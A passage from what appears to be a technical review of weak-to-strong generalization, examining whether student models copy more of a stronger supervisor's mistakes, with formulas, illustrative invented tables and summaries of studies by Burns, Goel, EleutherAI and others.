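Correcting a supervisor's confidence does not improve a filter if the labels stay in the same order. Shen proves that any strictly increasing adjustment leaves the AUROC and the possible selections unchanged. Such an adjustment can still improve soft labels. One that used 200 correctly labelled questions reduced the ECE of the smallest Gemma 3 model on ARC-Challenge from 0.69 to 0.03. Softening all the probabilities left the ECE at 0.26, because softening could not lower the confidence below 50% and the model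 was right only a quarter of the time.

Filtering also removes difficult questions, along with whatever the student could have learned from them. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that stricter filtering made the remaining labels more accurate, and then used the trained student to label the discarded questions. Lang and colleagues' argument from neighbouring inputs implies that a student can also learn to answer questions left out of its training if enough of their neighbours have correct labels.

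A filter may also remove scattered errors that would have averaged out, and let through a mistake that the supervisor makes confidently on a whole group of inputs. This matters for labels written by language models, because their errors follow patterns. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' errors in labeling the relation between two words in a sentence with artificial errors at a similar rate of about 50%. The models' accuracy varied much more between classes than accuracy under the artificial errors did, and their confusions reflected how the classes are related. Three language models also confused similar classes, which the researchers took as further evidence that the errors depend on meaning.

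Khan and Misri filtered their training data this way before adding any errors. A language model wrote messages for each intended answer, and a second pass chose an answer without seeing the intended one. They kept a message only if the two answers matched. They point out that this cannot remove a mistake that both passes make.

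## Whether students copy more of the mistakes of stronger supervisors

Researchers can look for copying directly by measuring agreement on mistakes, which is the share of the supervisor's wrong answers that the student repeats. If stronger supervisors make more learnable errors, this share should rise with the supervisor's strength if the student model is kept the same.

On yes-or-no tasks, agreement and accuracy are closely linked. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on a share $e$ of the items, and the student accepts a share $g$ of its right labels and a share $m$ of its wrong ones, so that $m$ is the agreement on mistakes. Then

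$$\text{student accuracy}=(1-e)\,g+e\,(1-m),\qquad \text{overall agreement}=(1-e)\,g+e\,m.$$

For example, if the supervisor is right on 60% of items and the student accepts 90% of its right labels and 60% of its wrong ones, the student is right on 54% + 16% = 70% of items.

### Larger students repeat fewer mistakes

In their 2023 experiments, Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with their supervisors on new items. After plain fine-tuning, students of all sizes agreed with their supervisors often, and in many cases noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. The researchers concluded that the students were imitating some of the supervisors' errors. If the two models' mistakes were independent, agreement would be lower than the supervisor's accuracy, provided that both models are right more than half the time. So the models shared mistakes, but the student need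 not have learned them from the labels.

Larger students agreed less with their supervisors than smaller students did, especially on items the supervisor got wrong. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels it is given. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when data are limited. They also cite studies from 2018 and 2021 in which networks failed to reproduce another network's predictions despite having enough capacity.

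The paper is inconsistent about whether it used early stopping on the language datasets. The main text describes the comparison as made without it, but the appendix describes stopping based on accuracy on held-out weak labels. Stopping that way selects the point in training where the student best matches its supervisor, so it can't explain the low agreement.

In chess, agreement also fell as student size increased, but under the smallest supervisors the students' accuracy hardly changed. A chess position has many bad moves, so a student can avoid its supervisor's mistake and make a different one.

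The paper does not isolate the effect of supervisor size at a fixed student size. The researchers trained students under several supervisors and marked each supervisor's size by color in their graphs, but they analysed agreement only by student size. They summarise the trend as agreement falling when the gap between student and supervisor widens. For a fixed student, a stronger supervisor means a smaller gap, so one might expect more agreement with its mistakes, as the shift hypothesis also predicts. But models of similar ability may also make similar mistakes without either learning from the other.

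They do report how PGR changes with the supervisor. On the language datasets and in chess, it rose as supervisors grew. But PGR can rise even when students copy a larger share of their supervisors' mistakes, because it also depends on how many right labels the students reject. In the example above, a ceiling of 90% gives a PGR of 33%. Suppose a better supervisor is right on 80% of items, and the student accepts 97% of its right labels and 65% of its wrong ones. With the same ceiling, the student is right on 84.6% of items and its PGR rises to 46%, although it repeats a larger share of the mistakes.

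### Why overfitting is worst at large gaps

Burns and colleagues use the term overfitting when a student copies its supervisor's errors late in training, even if it has not memorised particular training examples. On the chatbot preference task, students only slightly stronger than their supervisors usually improved throughout training. Much stronger students often improved at first and then got worse, well before they had seen every example once. Stopping training when the student scored best against correct labels raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on this task. On the language datasets, it raised PGR by 10 points compared with stopping when the student scored best against the weak labels.

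*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* likewise reports significant overfitting in mathematics and attributes it to strong models' ability to fit wrong labels.

This is compatible with the finding that students copy the fewest mistakes when the gap is large, because overfitting is a change during training, while agreement on mistakes is measured at one moment. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two can both hold for a supervisor that is wrong on 40 of 100 items.

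| Student | Supervisor's mistakes repeated at the student's best moment | Repeated at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly stronger than the supervisor | 34 | 35 |
| Much stronger | 18 | 24 |

If nothing else changes, overfitting lowers the much stronger student's accuracy by six points and the weaker student's by one. The much stronger student still repeats far fewer mistakes at the end. The weaker student loses little because it was already wrong on most of those items.

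Part of the measured overfitting may also be an artefact. Burns and colleagues note that their best accuracies may be slightly too high, because each evaluation is noisy and the highest of many noisy measurements is likely to be high partly by chance.

More data or much larger gaps could still bring the two findings into conflict. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves for a simplified network that, when weak labels are abundant, the student surpasses its supervisor early in training, while its training loss is still large. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite experiments in which additional labels eventually removed the student's advantage, including for pairs of models with a large gap in capacity. Low agreement on mistakes at large gaps may therefore hold only for the amounts of data that Burns and colleagues used.

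A 2025 forum post, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (also the title of an OpenAI paper), argues that a student must eventually learn to mimic its supervisor if the gap between them and the amount of data keep growing. The post compares this to faithfully emulating an old game console, which takes a computer far more powerful than the console. A student that is stronger than its supervisor, but not far stronger, may likewise be unable to imitate it. If this is right, agreement on mistakes would first fall as students grow and later rise again. Mimicry should also be easier, according to the post, when the student's pretraining text contains a lot of the supervisor's output.

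### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues designed the auxiliary confidence loss to let the student contradict its supervisor. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of "yes" that the student gives for input $x$, and $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's soft label. The student's own answer, $\hat f_t(x)$, is 1 if $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. With CE standing for cross-entropy, the student minimises

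$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f_t(x)\big).$$

This is equivalent to training on a mixed label, $(1-\alpha)f_w(x)+\alpha\hat f_t(x)$. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 80% and the student's own answer is "no", then $\alpha=0.75$ lowers the probability of "yes" in the mixed label to 20%, so the label favours "no". The researchers chose the threshold $t$ so that half of the examples in each batch counted as "yes", because their datasets were balanced. They raised $\alpha$ from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

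Once $\alpha$ reaches one half, the mixed label can no longer favour an answer that the student rejects, however confident the supervisor is. The supervisor therefore has most of its influence before that point. A student that has not adopted a mistake by then is unlikely to learn it from that item's label, though training on other items can still change its answer. The loss also reinforces any mistakes the student has already adopted.

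With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping training at the best moment, rather than choosing when to stop using the weak labels, improved PGR by 15 points with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss, so there was less overfitting left to avoid with the confidence loss.

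The loss also lowered students' agreement with their supervisors, mainly on the supervisors' mistakes. In a handful of its most successful cases, students' agreement with their supervisors was lower than the students' own accuracy. By the formulas above, this happens on yes-or-no tasks exactly when $m$ is below one half, so these students repeated fewer than half of their supervisors' mistakes. In the remaining cases, students presumably repeated at least half.

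EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model as the supervisor and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the student. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss did better than plain fine-tuning on 16 of them, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is compatible with the original results, because EleutherAI estimates that the loss had little effect in the original experiment for models of about these sizes.

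EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its training data and trained a fresh copy of the student on the new labels. Repeating this step should have helped if the first student had corrected many mistakes and the second could correct more, but it brought no consistent improvement. The experiment used a single supervisor and measured performance, not how often students repeated the supervisor's mistakes, so it can't show whether students copy more mistakes from stronger supervisors.

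### Mistakes the student would make anyway

Some items are harder than others, which can make any two models' mistakes look alike. This can also make agreement on mistakes rise with the supervisor's strength, even if the student copies nothing. A stronger supervisor fails mostly on hard items, and the student would get some of those wrong whatever labels it trained on.

Take 100 yes-or-no questions and a student trained on correct labels, which has never seen the supervisors' answers. The numbers are again invented.

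| Questions | Weaker supervisor's mistakes | Stronger supervisor's mistakes | Student's chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 20 | 1 | 0% |
| 30 medium | 12 | 3 | 5% |
| 20 hard | 8 | 8 | 30% |

If mistakes are independent among equally hard questions, this student also makes 7.5% of the weaker supervisor's mistakes and 21% of the stronger one's, so agreement on mistakes nearly triples without any copying.

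The test therefore needs a control student trained on correct labels. Weak-to-strong experiments already include one to measure the strong ceiling, so researchers only have to record what share of each supervisor's mistakes it also makes. Subtracting that share from the share that the weak-to-strong student makes leaves the part that came from training on weak labels.

Not all the mistakes a student shares with its supervisor are copied, even when a control student trained on correct labels avoids them. The retraining experiment by Zhou and colleagues showed that two training runs on identical correct labels give different answers to some questions, so comparing the control with a second control run would measure how much disagreement arises by chance. Wrong labels can also make a student worse in general, without teaching it any particular mistake. Training a student on correct labels with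 random flips at the supervisor's error rate would measure that effect.

### An estimate that most student errors are learned

In the online debate about Yudkowsky's claims, one participant estimated how much of a student's error comes from its supervisor, using approximate numbers read off the graphs of Burns and colleagues. The supervisor was right on about 60% of items. The student agreed with it on about 90% of those and, for a medium-sized student, on about 70% of the items the supervisor got wrong. The student therefore gave the same wrong answer as its supervisor on 40% × 70% = 28% of all items, and was wrong alone on 60% × 10% = 6%. The participant attributed 28 of the 34 percentage points of error to learning the supervisor's mistakes, and called this the main obstacle to better performance.

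Another participant replied that this would be right only if a student trained on correct labels made none of those mistakes. The participant gave the example of students about the same size as their supervisor, which agree with it on most of its mistakes. Training such a student on correct labels would roughly reproduce the supervisor, mistakes included, so hardly any of the agreement can be overfitting.

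Without the control's error on the items the supervisor got wrong, we can only estimate a rough range for how many of the 28 points come from training on weak labels. Suppose PGR is 25%, about the median for the largest student under the smallest supervisor. The student in the estimate is right on 66% of items, 6 points more than its supervisor, which puts the ceiling at 84%. The control, a student trained on correct labels, would then be wrong on 16% of all items. Training on weak labels accounts for only 12 of the 28 points if all of the control's errors are on items the supervisor got wrong, and for all 28 if none are.

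The estimate may therefore greatly overstate how much of the student's total error is learned. Its conclusion is more reliable for the gap between the student and its ceiling, which is 18 points in this example. At most 6 of those points can come from items the supervisor labelled correctly, so at least two thirds of the gap comes from items it labelled incorrectly.

A similar problem arises with labels written by large language models. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), a smaller model learned from such labels to find names in text and sort them by type. The paper reports what share of the trained model's errors fell where the labelling model, prompted directly, also made an error:

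| Error by the trained model | Share at places where the labelling model also erred |
|---|---|
| Marked only part of a name, or too much | 81.1% |
| Missed a name | 78.9% |
| Marked something that is not a name | 63.4% |
| Gave a name the wrong type | 55.1% |

The paper concludes that the trained model largely inherits missed names and wrong boundaries. The highest figures are close to the 28 out of 34 (82%) in the online estimate and need the same correction, because some names have unclear boundaries and a model trained on correct labels would make some of these errors too. The differences between error types are more informative than the high figures, but the types may also differ in how often both models would fail independently.

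### The experiments by Goel and colleagues

Goel and colleagues (2025) ran weak-to-strong training with this control. They paired each of four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks with the confidence loss. Before training, they measured how similar each supervisor was to its student with CAPA, their measure of shared mistakes beyond chance.

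Students gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but much of this reflects the difference in starting accuracy. A student that can't yet do a task makes different mistakes from a supervisor trained on it, and also has the most to gain. Controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35. This was still statistically significant, but similarity explained only about 12% of the remaining variation in gains.

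If stronger supervisors resemble their students more, this result suggests that students would gain less from them than their accuracy alone predicts. However, the comparison covers different tasks as well as different models, so it does not directly test the effect of supervisor strength.

A better measure of copying comes from new items that the supervisor got wrong and the model trained on correct labels got right. The weak-to-strong student got 71.9% of these right. The tasks had two possible answers, so it gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28.1%. The 28.1% is roughly an upper limit on copying among these items, since another training run on correct labels would also produce some of these errors.

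The student was right on 42.2% of the items that the supervisor got right and the model trained on correct labels got wrong. It therefore agreed with the supervisor more often when the supervisor was right than when the supervisor was wrong, whereas a student that copied its supervisor indiscriminately would have agreed equally often in both cases. Goel and colleagues also found that students relied on what they knew before training more often on new items than on training items.

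Their average accuracies show roughly how large the confound is. Supervisors were right on 79.2% of items, weak-to-strong students on 82.5%, and the models trained on correct labels on 86.3%. An ideal combination of the supervisor and the model trained on correct labels would reach 89.2%. If that figure counts every item that at least one of them gets right, both were wrong on 10.8% of items and only the supervisor was wrong on 10.0%.

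A model that had never seen the supervisor's labels still made about half (52%) of the supervisor's mistakes. The weak-to-strong student made 28.1% of the remaining mistakes, or about 14% of all the supervisor's mistakes. Its raw agreement on mistakes could have been as high as 65%, but at most about 14 of those percentage points would have come from copying mistakes that training on correct labels avoids.

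Burns and colleagues had found that the confidence loss reduces copying, so it probably helped limit copying here. The supervisors were also fairly accurate, so the figures don't show what happens when a supervisor does little better than guessing. Goel and colleagues plot their results for each pair of models but discuss only the averages. Comparing the 28.1% figure across supervisors would come close to testing the shift hypothesis, although the four supervisors cover only a narrow range of sizes.

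### Experiments with supervisors of different sizes

Several newer studies vary the supervisor, but they mostly report performance or overall similarity. In the mathematics experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the same 8-billion-parameter student learned from three Qwen3 supervisors. The table shows the student's test scores in percent when the labels were not filtered. The student scored 18.9% before training.

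| Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Student trained on its labels | Student trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 4.3 | 26.0 | 27.4 |
| 4 billion | 10.9 | 27.2 | 28.7 |
| 8 billion | 18.9 | 26.8 | 28.4 |

Students scored 1.4 to 1.6 points lower when trained on a supervisor's labels than when trained on correct ones. The loss was about the same for every supervisor, although the strongest scored more than four times as high as the weakest. If the stronger supervisors also made fewer errors on the training problems, each of their errors did more harm, as the shift hypothesis predicts. But the students were trained with reinforcement learning, and some Qwen models lose little accuracy in such training even when many rewards are wrong, so the accuracy of the labels may have mattered little here.

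*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes closer to separating a supervisor's size from its accuracy. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that the supervisor assigns to them. In every observed pair with a weaker supervisor, the student's best score exceeded the supervisor's, and the margin was smaller when the models were closer in size. Across pairs, the student's lowest error was nearly proportional to the supervisor's error. When two supervisors had the same score, the smaller one produced the better student.

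Together, the last two findings mean that a student kept a larger share of a larger supervisor's error. This favours the shift hypothesis, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The supervisors with unusually low scores for their size were models from earlier rounds of distillation, which may have unusual errors. The student's measured error also includes mistakes that it would have made after training on correct answers.

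Studies of image classifiers have similar limits. *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* (2026) makes the right comparison by training the same network, ResNet-50, with a very small supervisor and with a somewhat larger one. But it measures how far the student's probabilities were from each supervisor's over all images, and does not treat these distances as comparable between supervisors. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (Yaşar, 2026) found that agreement on the top answer stayed flat across four pairs of networks. This measure includes images both networks got right, so it could hide a change in how often they shared mistakes.

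In particle physics, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) trained small networks to recognise jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The supervisors were stronger than the students, but the study used the right control, comparing each student with the same network trained without a supervisor. Over 30 pairs, supervision more than halved the average distance between the student's and the supervisor's probabilities, and it removed many more mistakes than it added.

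Supervision did most of its harm where the supervisor was least confident. The supervisor misclassified about half of the top-quark jets in its least confident group. Students trained without a supervisor did better than the supervisor on those jets, and supervision made students more likely to repeat its mistakes. In the most confident groups, the students agreed with the supervisor even before it could influence them. Students may therefore make a supervisor's confident mistakes anyway, in which case raw agreement would exaggerate how much they learn from a confident supervisor.
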